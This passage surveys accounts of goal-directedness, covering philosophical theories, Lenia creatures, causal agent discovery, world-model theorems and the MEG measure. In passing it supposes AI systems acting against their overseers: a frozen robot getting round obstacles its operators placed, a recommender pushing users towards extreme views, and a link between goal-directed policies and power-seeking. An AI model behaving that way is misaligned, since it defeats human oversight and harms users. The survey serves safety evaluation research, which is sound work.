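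Bedau objects to the view that a system has a goal only relative to human interest in it, because undiscovered organisms would then have no goals and somebody who cared about the marble could give it one. Dennett's account is less vulnerable to this objection than it might seem, because predicting a system successfully is harder than taking an interest in it. Dennett also argued that the patterns behind such predictions exist whether or not anybody uses them, and that Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would miss something real if they didn't see these patterns. This leaves open how much better the prediction has to be, and compared with what. MEG tries to settle both questions by calculation.

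### Goals of one's own

The thermostat is set to 20°C because a person wanted a warm room. Busseniers and colleagues argue that the goals of thermostats and guided weapons come from their designers, while an organism's goal is its own, because the processes that make up the organism continually rebuild the parts that carry them out. Philosophers call this the organisational view.

The paper models self-rebuilding with lists of chemical reactions. Take three substances and the reactions a → b, b → c and c → b. Nothing makes a, so it runs out, and b and c are left turning into each other. A set of substances is self-maintaining if there is some way of running all its reactions at least once that leaves no less of anything than before. The pair b and c meets this condition. Under the reactions 2a → b and b → a, the pair a and b does not, even though each substance is produced as well as consumed,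 because eight units of a become four of b, then four of a, and so on down. Since b and c are self-maintaining without facing or responding to any threat, self-maintenance in this sense can at most be an ingredient of having a goal. Busseniers and colleagues present self-maintenance as a basic structure from which goals can emerge.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that returning to an attractor is too permissive a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all behave stably, for different reasons. They require an autonomous system to rebuild the structures that keep it working, as a cell does when it makes its own membrane. A candle flame fails this test because it melts the wax that feeds it but does not make its wick. An agent must also anticipate what may happen and change how it deals with its surroundings accordingly. They do not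 claim that having a purpose of its own is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

Many goals have nothing to do with staying in existence, which is a problem for the organisational view. Salmon, for example, swim upriver, spawn and die. Busseniers and colleagues accept that some goals are independent of survival or work against it. Barandiaran and Rama link goals to survival more loosely. They treat particular goals as temporary attractors in an animal's sensing and moving, which serve, through chains of means and ends, to maintain the whole organisation of that activity. On this view, the squirrel's digging has a goal because of its place in the squirrel's way of life. The robot that lifts a ball over barriers has no such life, so its goal is not its own, although this does not make the robot any easier to stop.

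### Goals as attractors

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) identifies a goal with a particular kind of attractor. By definition, every state in an attractor's basin leads to that attractor, so the system shows what biologists call equifinality, reaching the same end from different beginnings. It is persistent because, after a push that leaves it inside the basin, it heads for the attractor again from its new state. It is plastic because different starting states lie on different paths to the attractor. None of this requires the future to affect the present, because the system reaches the attractor by following a rule under which each state determines the next.

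So far this fits the ball as well as the squirrel. Heylighen therefore requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, meaning the system needs a continuing supply of energy to stay there. A ball stays at the bottom of a bowl without any, but a room with a thermostat needs heating to stay at 20°C on a cold night. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a project description from CLEA, the Brussels research centre where Heylighen works, lists thermostats alongside hearts and macrophages, the cells that chase invaders in the body.

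The energy condition admits some systems that one would want to exclude. A pendulum clock takes energy from a falling weight, and if someone nudges the pendulum, its swing returns to the usual width. The usual swing is an attractor far from equilibrium, so by this condition the clock has a goal, which *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* expressly denied. A hurricane seems to meet the condition too. The reason for excluding the ball is intuition. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, quote Heylighen as saying that the ball does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness".

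Their own experiments concern systems for which energy isn't defined at all. Lenia is a continuous relative of the Game of Life. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1, and at every step it takes a weighted average of the cells around it, then grows or shrinks by an amount that depends on the average:

```
new value  =  old value + step size × growth(weighted average)
```

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. Under some rules, compact patterns form that glide across the grid and keep their shape, and people who work with Lenia call them creatures. Cool and colleagues took four of these and blacked out parts of the grid. A cell near a blacked-out region leaves the hidden cells out of its average and gives the visible ones proportionally more weight, so if half the weight is hidden, the rest counts double. They set each creature off in 360 directions in each of ten environments, for 2,000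 steps at a time.

Three of the four creatures tended to avoid the hidden regions, though nobody had designed them to. Orbium bends away before its body reaches the region, because its outer cells average over an area that extends ahead of it. Another follows the region's edge, and a third sometimes collapses into a pulsing blob, then travels back in the opposite direction. The fourth dies on contact. Cool and colleagues named the behaviour "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown. The name overstates the behaviour, because the hidden region disturbs the creature's own growth, and they compare the response to the way an amoeba turns from damage.

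To find out why the creatures differ, they placed a permanent hidden square, three cells by three, on each active cell of every creature in turn. Hiding part of the right flank generally turned a creature left, and hiding part of the left flank generally turned it right. The largest turns came from squares placed next to the spots where a square killed the creature or changed it permanently. Large turns occurred only when the creature's shape became badly distorted and took a long time to recover, but many such recoveries produced hardly any turn.

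Cool and colleagues explain this in terms of the basin. A creature's attractor is its shape, whatever its position or heading, so it can turn and still be the same creature. After a disturbance pushes it close to the edge of the basin, it can return to the same shape on a new heading. They call this partial equifinality. The creature that dies on contact can also turn, but it seldom does because the lethal area covers most of its front.

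Partial equifinality can't be enough for a goal, because a ball in a long, level gutter has it. If the ball is knocked at a slant, it settles at the bottom again, further along. But that shift has no tendency to take the ball away from harm, and Cool and colleagues admit that basin geometry as they describe it doesn't guarantee this for the creatures either. The creatures could have turned towards the hidden region. The researchers also didn't map the edge of a basin directly, which is computationally infeasible for a grid of continuous values. They inferred its position from one kind of disturbance at one scale. Their test of whether a creature has recovered compares the sorted cell values but not their positions, so in principle a scrambled creature could pass. Nobody can yet predict from a Lenia rule whether its creatures will avoid anything.

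Cool and colleagues suggest that the geometry of basins might one day yield a measure of goal-directedness with no condition on energy, but they leave the question open. Under such a measure, the ball would again count as goal-directed, at the lowest end of the scale.

### Where a designer has to choose

| Account | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (1943) | no, it supplies no energy | yes | yes |
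| Nagel | no, if the independence condition holds | yes | yes |
| Wright | no | yes, through its designer | yes |
| Dennett | no, the stance adds nothing | barely | yes |
| Organisational view | no | only a borrowed goal | yes |
| Heylighen | no, it rests at equilibrium | yes | yes |

The agreement about the squirrel holds for a broad sense of "goal". Samir Okasha separates the mid-century debate from a later one in the study of animal behaviour, over whether any animals other than humans are capable of goal-directed behaviour. The agreement about the ball is weaker than it looks, because people exclude it for very different reasons, and several of those reasons fail to exclude a slightly more elaborate pendulum.

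The disagreement about the thermostat matters most when the thermostat is faulty. Suppose the dial is set to 20 but the room stays at 30, whatever the weather. The goal is 30 on Heylighen's account, but on Wright's it is still 20 and the thermostat is failing to reach it. An engineer repairing the thermostat needs Wright's answer, while someone predicting what it will do if a window is opened needs Heylighen's. The same is true of far more capable machines, but confusing the two answers there is dangerous, because the purpose a machine's makers intended is a poor guide to the state it will maintain.

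A designer also has to decide whether a goal must be the system's own. That question matters for the origin of life and perhaps for what people owe to a system, but who set the goal makes no difference when predicting whether a machine will get round an obstacle, including one that its operators put there.

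## Finding the agent by changing what its actions do

Wright's account of goals suggested an experiment in which we change what an action brings about and see whether the action changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on that experiment by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, since it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers minded high prices more. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

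The definition also answers the question about the liver, which Flint declined to answer. Suppose an employer promises to pay somebody the same salary whether they are sick or healthy. The person's liver now hardly affects their bank balance, but it works exactly as before, so increasing the balance was never its goal. The person, however, may well adapt by taking more days off. Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargetability alone could locate the agent like this, because changing almost any part of a system changes where the system ends up.

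### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's utility is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Choosing right therefore gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it a 0.30 chance. If p is the chance of keeping its footing and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, the difference between the two choices is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when choosing right is better.

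| p | q | Value of right | Value of left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

Moving the cheese or making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way reverses the mouse's choice. Doing both at once leaves the choice unchanged, as does moving the cheese only some of the time, as in the last row. A system that behaves the same after a change may therefore still be an agent, unless the experimenter has checked that the change made a different action better.

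The mouse also has to find out about the change. If someone moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has learned its habits, the mouse still runs to the right. The experimenter has to move the cheese on every trial and wait until the mouse has had time to learn.

### Drawing the rules as well as the events

An ordinary causal graph of the mouse is choice → position → cheese. It has the same shape as fire → smoke → alarm, so it doesn't show that the mouse is trying to get the cheese while the fire isn't trying to set off the alarm. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each event, which represents the rule for how that event responds to its causes. These rules include the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the way somebody places the cheese.

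```
         +=====================================+
         v                                     |
   [choice rule] <------ [slip rule]     [cheese rule]
         |                    |                |
         v                    v                v
       choice ----------> position -----> gets cheese
```

The arrows in the bottom row run from the choice towards its results, but the arrows between the rules run the other way, because changing how the results come about changes how the mouse chooses. The fire has no such arrow, because making the alarm less sensitive doesn't change how the fire burns. An arrow from an outcome's rule to a choice's rule thus represents Wright's "because". It doesn't require the future to act on the past, because the rule for placing the cheese already held on earlier trials, when the mouse learned from it.

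Arrows from the slip rule and the cheese rule both enter the mouse's policy, but the mouse wants only the cheese. Cutting the link from position to cheese shows this. If the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse is standing, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. The arrow from the slip rule therefore disappears, which shows that position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The arrow from the cheese rule stays, because nothing in the graph comes after the cheese and so there is no link to cut.

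A second check cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects, for instance by putting the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese goes, it was responding because its choice affected the outcome. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it remains after the first cut but disappears after the second. The double line in the drawing marks the only terminal arrow.

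### The procedure and what it assumes

The same steps work on a system that nobody has yet divided into agents and surroundings:

1. Hold every variable but two fixed from outside, vary one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair in both directions, including the rules.
2. Make the two cuts for each arrow between rules, and mark the terminal arrows.
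3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its rule, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its rule.
4. Assign decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect to the same agent.

This procedure takes a lot of work even in the mouse example. The mouse's graph has six variables, which make thirty ordered pairs, and for each pair the experimenter may have to try every combination of settings of the other four variables. Measuring a rule also takes many trials after learning has settled, and strictly speaking infinitely many. The procedure suits simulations, where trials are easy to run, and thought experiments.

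Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions lead causally to its utilities, and no shared utility or other such path connects it to another agent. Agents always choose the best policy, given how everything else works and how other agents will choose. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one. The only rules that terminal arrows enter are those of decisions. Finally, the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes by any deterministic rule.

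The assumption about terminal arrows comes close to assuming the answer, because the procedure also uses such arrows to recognise decisions. So the theorem shows that the procedure is consistent with a picture of agents as perfect maximisers, but it can't show that this picture is right. A real mouse that keeps running to the right out of habit breaks the assumption that agents always choose the best policy. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds every decision whose effects are in the graph and matter enough to the agent, but it may also report decisions that aren't there.

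The assumption about separate agents fails in assistance games, which designers care about. In these games, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and the two share one utility. The procedure merges them into a single agent. Kenton and colleagues believe that the graph of rules is still correct and that only the step from the graph to the agents goes wrong.

### A recommender that works from a model of its user

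The procedure is most useful for correcting diagrams that researchers have drawn by hand. Some researchers fear that content recommenders push people towards extreme opinions because extreme people are easier to predict. Everitt and others had proposed to remove this incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinion, instead of the user's actual clicks. In their graph, the recommended content affects the user's later opinion, but no arrow leads from there to the predicted clicks, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change the user's opinion.

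Whether that is true depends on where the model came from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm video earns five clicks, while an inflammatory one earns four if it leaves users' opinions unchanged and eight if it makes them more extreme. If past users did become more extreme, a model fitted to their records predicts eight clicks for the inflammatory video, and the system recommends it. If their opinions had not changed, the model would predict four, and the system would recommend the calm one. A change in how people react to content therefore changes the model's predictions, which change what the system recommends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system can be said to influence its users in a goal-directed way.

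The earlier conclusion stands if the predictions come from another source that does not record how the content affects people's opinions. The ordinary graph looks the same in both cases, so nobody could have found the mistake by studying it. Kenton and colleagues would trust conclusions about incentives drawn from such a graph only if no rules except those for decisions depend on other rules.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

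Levine's thermostat keeps the same policy when someone connects it to an air conditioner, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same reasoning applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Training in a changed world would produce a different policy, but a policy frozen after training generally stays the same when the world changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

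This verdict seems wrong for a frozen policy that is good at its job. Flint's robot would keep lifting the ball over its operators' barriers after someone froze its policy, so a system that is "not an agent" can still get in people's way. But the verdict is useful for prediction. If someone swaps the frozen robot's left and right motor cables, it will probably drive in the wrong direction without correcting itself. A definition that counted every competent machine as an agent would not help us predict this.

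A policy with frozen weights can also respond to new information about what its actions do. If a user tells a language model that a command which used to copy files now deletes them, the model may stop using the command. Kenton and colleagues are confident that humans are agents partly because it is easy to tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. By that standard, a frozen language model passes the test for every change that it can read about and act on.

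So the verdict on frozen policies doesn't make the definition defective, but the verdict is incomplete unless the tester specifies which system was tested and how that system could learn of the change. The tester should run the experiment both with retraining, to see what the training process selects for, and without it, to see what the finished system will do when its surroundings change.

### Who decides what counts as a rule?

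The language model example exposes a weakness in the definition, because the user's message could be a report that a rule has changed or one more thing that the model observes under a fixed policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this its first objection. (Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt co-wrote both this paper and *Discovering Agents*.) In its example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. The procedure finds an agent if the researcher labels the cheese's location as a mechanism, but not if the researcher labels it as an ordinary variable, even though the mouse and the cheese are the same in both cases.

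*Discovering Agents* distinguishes rules from events by how long a change to them lasts. A change to a rule lasts through all the trials, so the mouse can learn from it, whereas a change to an event affects one trial after the learning is over. This works for a laboratory mouse, but for a system that learns within a conversation, it is less clear where one trial ends and the next begins.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the results also depend on which variables a researcher includes. In their example, the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the graph includes the blueprint but omits correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. They find each answer reasonable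 in its context, which is true for thermometers.

The choice of graph can matter more in a common reinforcement learning design, where a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the best prediction. A detailed graph contains two agents, one aiming for accurate predictions and the other for actions the critic rates highly, while a coarser graph contains a single agent aiming for reward. Both graphs are accurate, but a researcher who draws the detailed one and treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

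MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, because it draws an arrow whenever a change in one variable makes any difference to another. Consider a mouse that goes right 61 per cent of the time, and still goes right 60 per cent of the time after the cheese is moved to the left. With enough trials, the procedure would give that mouse the same label as one that switches sides every time, although the theorem no longer applies to such a poor maximiser. They add that the procedure is theoretical and hard to apply. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how goal-directed a system is, but they concede that the result may not hold when conditions change, and suggest that applying MEG under interventions might help.

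### What an adaptable system must have learned

A system could adapt to one reversed control with a simple trick, but adapting to nearly every change seems to require knowledge of how the world works, as people have long suspected. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, but they proved something weaker. Their proof concerned a regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be to take the same action in every state.

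*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved a result closer to that title. The method is to find the point at which a decision switches. Suppose a doctor has to guess whether each patient on a ward has an infection, without examining anyone, and scores a point for every correct guess. Normally, a share r of the patients would be infected. The doctor is then told that a share m of the patients, picked at random, has had a drug that always cures the infection. The infected share falls to (1 − m)r, so the best guess changes from yes to no when that product falls below one half. If the doctor changes the guess at m = 0.375, an observer can work out that r must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, even if the doctor has never stated it.

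An observer who repeats this with many mixtures of changes can work out which variables cause which, and how strongly. For example, if banning smoking on the ward moves the doctor's switching point, then smoking affects infection. According to the theorem, the best policies under all such changes determine the complete causal graph, and the probabilities in it, for everything that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent falls slightly short of the best policies, the recovered model has small errors, proportional to the shortfall, and may lack some weak causal links.

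The conditions are strict:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of changes to every relevant variable in its environment, where each change alters a variable without regard to the others.
- Somebody tells the agent what has changed. (This makes the result stronger, since adapting to unannounced changes is at least as hard.)
- The best policy must depend on the environment, and the theorem covers almost all such tasks, not quite all. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers.
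- The decision must not affect the part of the world that determines the utility, except through the score itself. The doctor's guess meets this condition because guessing doesn't infect anybody.

The mouse doesn't meet the last condition, since its choice moves it to a different square. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because they used the condition mainly to simplify the proof. They also prove the converse: an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function in the same environment. The causal model a system learns in order to pursue one target robustly could therefore, in principle, be used to pursue a different one.

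A later theorem does cover agents that act on their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an instruction, such as "reach this state, then that one". The number of steps in the longest sequence of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Its policy then determines, for every state and action, the probability P of each possible next state, with an error of at most

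```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For a move that works three times in four, like the mouse's, and a δ of 0.1, the error at depth 2 could be as large as 0.65, which barely narrows down a number between 0 and 1. At depth 50 the error is at most 0.09, and at depth 1,000 at most 0.02. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it achieves that rate on long enough goals.

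In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. One is for a move to work at most r times in 100 tries, and the other is for it to work more than r times. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely. If the move has a 75% chance of working, the agent prefers "more than r" for every r up to 74 and "at most r" from 75 upwards. The switch shows that the move's chance of working is between about 74.3% and 75.2%.

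This theorem requires an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the complete state, the probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. The requirement of a depth above 1 cannot be dropped. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer any of the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is perfect only at goals about the next step, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

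Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. But the environment was tiny, and the researchers leave scaling the method up to future work.

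The thermostat works without a model, but it isn't a counterexample to either theorem because it handles only one kind of goal and doesn't adapt to changes.

Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean that someone could calculate the model from the agent's policy. They make no claim about how the agent uses the model, so their result doesn't show that a capable agent consults one when it plans. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would contain a model in this sense. The calculation requires giving the agent goals and knowing that it pursues them, so it would not settle whether Levine's pizza drone had a bad map or a malicious goal.

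## Measuring how strongly behaviour is directed at a goal

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure called MEG to replace the causal test's yes-or-no answer with a number. It builds on Dennett's idea that we attribute goals to a system because they predict its behaviour well, and it measures how well they do so. For a mouse, MEG measures how much better "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts the mouse's moves than random guessing does.

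### From a mouse to a number

This time there is no ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse can tell which, and it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pick the decisions and a candidate utility function. Here the decision is which way to go, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
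3. Among those policies, find the one that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which gives an average utility of 0.6. It could do this in several ways, such as always succeeding when the cheese is on the right and succeeding only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the left. The most random way is to go wrong 20 per cent of the time on both sides, and using this policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how often it succeeds. Including a policy for every level of success means that a clumsy mouse can still count as wanting cheese.

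A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best model gives 0.8 to the move towards the cheese and 0.2 to the other, so it scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (0.69 nats make one bit). For a mouse that never misses, the best model predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, which gives a MEG of 0.69. In general,

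```
MEG(π)  =  max   average under π of   Σ [ log m(choice) − log(1/options) ]
            m
```

where π is the policy under study, m ranges over the policies from step 2, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions.

| Trials in which the mouse gets the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be given a minus sign when a policy does worse than random, but they leave this out for simplicity. Anyone examining a real machine should include the sign, because without it a system directed at harming its users gets the same score for "users' welfare" as one directed at helping them.

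For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The search in step 3 is then for a single number, the rationality parameter β. For a single decision, the model gives each option a weight of e^(β × expected utility). When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the model approaches perfect play. The 80 per cent mouse has a β of log 2, which gives its two options weights of 2 and ½, so the first has a probability of 2 out of 2½, or 80 per cent. To find β, a program raises it while the model achieves less expected utility than the real system and lowers it while the model achieves more. The search has only one peak, so the program can't stop at a wrong one.

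The program compares only average utilities, so for a known utility function, two policies with the same average get the same MEG. The mouse that errs only on the left therefore also scores 0.19. A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because it gets the cheese only half the time. MEG is thus the amount of randomness a system has to give up to reach the same average utility as the system being measured.

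### Three proved properties

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, does not change MEG. The same policies remain the most random ones for their level of success, and only the labels on the levels change. An older method for inferring goals from behaviour, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, lacks this property if one simply plugs a known utility function into it. Its prediction of the perfect mouse scores −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with +2 and −2, so the mouse would look keener on cheese because somebody had changed the units. (The paper sets these two figures next to the 0.19 of the 80 per cent mouse, but they belong to the perfect one.)

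MEG ranges from 0, the score of a policy that chooses at random, to the sum of log(options) over all decisions. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the single best policy for the goal or the single worst. For 100 decisions with two options each, that limit is about 69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. A longer task can provide more evidence, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

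The third property is that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes the outcome, all policies have the same average utility. The most random policy with that average is random guessing, so the set contains no policy that predicts the mouse better than random guessing does.

### When nobody knows the goal

An examiner may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the search is small because the only possibilities are liking cheese, disliking it and not caring.

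The MEG of a system that follows instructions depends a good deal on the choice of target variables. Suppose a mouse is told to "fetch" the cheese in half the trials and "avoid" it in the other half, and always obeys. It gets the cheese half the time, so its MEG is 0 if the cheese is the only target variable. If the target variables also include the order, a utility function can reward obedience, and the MEG rises to 0.69.

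MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision is connected to a later outcome only through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. For any utility function over the outcome, we can give each intermediate state the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Every policy then has the same average utility under both functions, so any model of the system based on the outcome can also be based on the intermediate variables. The best model based on the intermediate variables is therefore at least as good as the best one based on the outcome. They conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow, so an examiner doesn't have to observe it until next week.

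The condition is strict, though. The perfect mouse uses its position to get cheese, but position alone doesn't account for the whole connection between the mouse's choice and whether it eats, because the cheese's location affects both. The mouse ends up on each side half the time, so its MEG towards position alone is 0. The theorem applies only to position and cheese location together. Even where it applies, we can't tell from the score whether the system wants the intermediate state for its own sake, which the cuts in the causal procedure were meant to test.

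### A cliff with a wind

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They calculated MEG once for this reward and once for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

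In the first experiment, the agent made a fixed share of its moves at random and otherwise took the best action. With 10 per cent random moves, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. With 50 per cent, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 70 per cent or more they were close to zero.

The figure of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that plays well nine times in ten, given that perfect play towards the same goal scored 37.8 in the second experiment. MEG for a known reward depends only on the average reward, so a nearly random policy must have been able to earn just as much, probably because the agent's slips beside the cliff lost it a lot of reward. The other figure, 26.1, better reflects how predictable the agent's moves still were.

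The second experiment kept the play perfect and made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four along the top row and the back column.

| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

An easier goal roughly halves the score for the true reward, although the decline isn't perfectly steady. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and so looks like an agent that wants only those. (In the first row the best-fitting utility scores less than the true reward, which could not happen in a complete search. The neural network can get stuck, so its figures are lower bounds.)

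A low MEG therefore doesn't mean that a system is weak or has no goal. By the same reasoning, a thermostat would score low in a house that stays near 20°C anyway, and much higher in one that doesn't.

### What the score depends on

The examiner's choice of variables can push MEG to either extreme. If the target variables are the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. The same problem arises with Dennett's lectern, which can be described as "wanting" to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model against the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. Conversely, a system pursuing a goal that involves variables the examiner left out will get a misleadingly low score.

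The score also depends on the situations sampled. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment, and their scores can differ by any amount. The calculation can use records of the system's behaviour, but it also requires running other policies in the same environment to see how well they do. In environments with many variables, this may take too much computation to carry out.

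Mistaken beliefs also make goal-directedness harder to measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on a wrong picture of its surroundings. Levine's pizza drone has a bad map, so it would get a low score for delivering pizza however hard it tried.

### A stricter rival than chance

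MEG compares how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour with how well random guessing does. Random guessing is easy to beat, and a simple mechanical rule might predict the behaviour just as well as the goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already built a test that compares the goal with a mechanical rule. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabola unexplained. For the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a short description, while a mechanical one would be a huge list of numbers. Orseau et al. consider the thermostat borderline because the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state.

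The test keeps two sets of hypotheses. Devices respond to their inputs by a fixed rule, perhaps with some errors, and agents mostly take the best action for some goal. If A is the probability that the agent hypotheses together give to the observed behaviour, and D the probability that the device hypotheses give to it, then with no initial preference for either,

```
probability that the system is an agent  =  A / (A + D)
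```

The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend on its last move and on which of six kinds of square lay in front of it, and an agent could want any one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. The odds also favoured a device when the triangle turned at every wall, because the rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts that behaviour better than "wanting to avoid walls" does. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent.

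The test gave odds of nearly 100,000 to one in favour of an agent for a wandering route that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. These odds were higher than for the direct route, because a longer walk supplies more evidence. The test therefore measures how confident one should be that a system has a goal, not how strongly the system pursues it. It also has no category for something that is neither an agent nor a device. It gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although both sets of hypotheses predicted the triangle's movement badly.

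In the most revealing run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. The triangle is almost certainly an agent if the hypotheses include agents that can switch goals, but without them, a device explains the same movements far better.

### Sorting networks by how they came about

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without searching through utility functions. They generate one set of policies at random, and a second by drawing random reward functions and solving for a policy that does well on each. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of drawing it by the second method divided by the probability of drawing it by the first. This ratio can be calculated directly only in tiny cases, so they train a classifier to tell which set a policy came from. If the classifier gives a probability of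 0.8 to the second set, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. They generate a third set from sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere and so favour policies that look far ahead.

In 10,000 small decision problems with 10 states and 4 actions, policies looked more goal-directed when they seldom took actions that left them in the same state and when they kept many states within reach. The first feature was the most useful clue. Xu and Rivera point out that earlier work had linked both features to seeking power.

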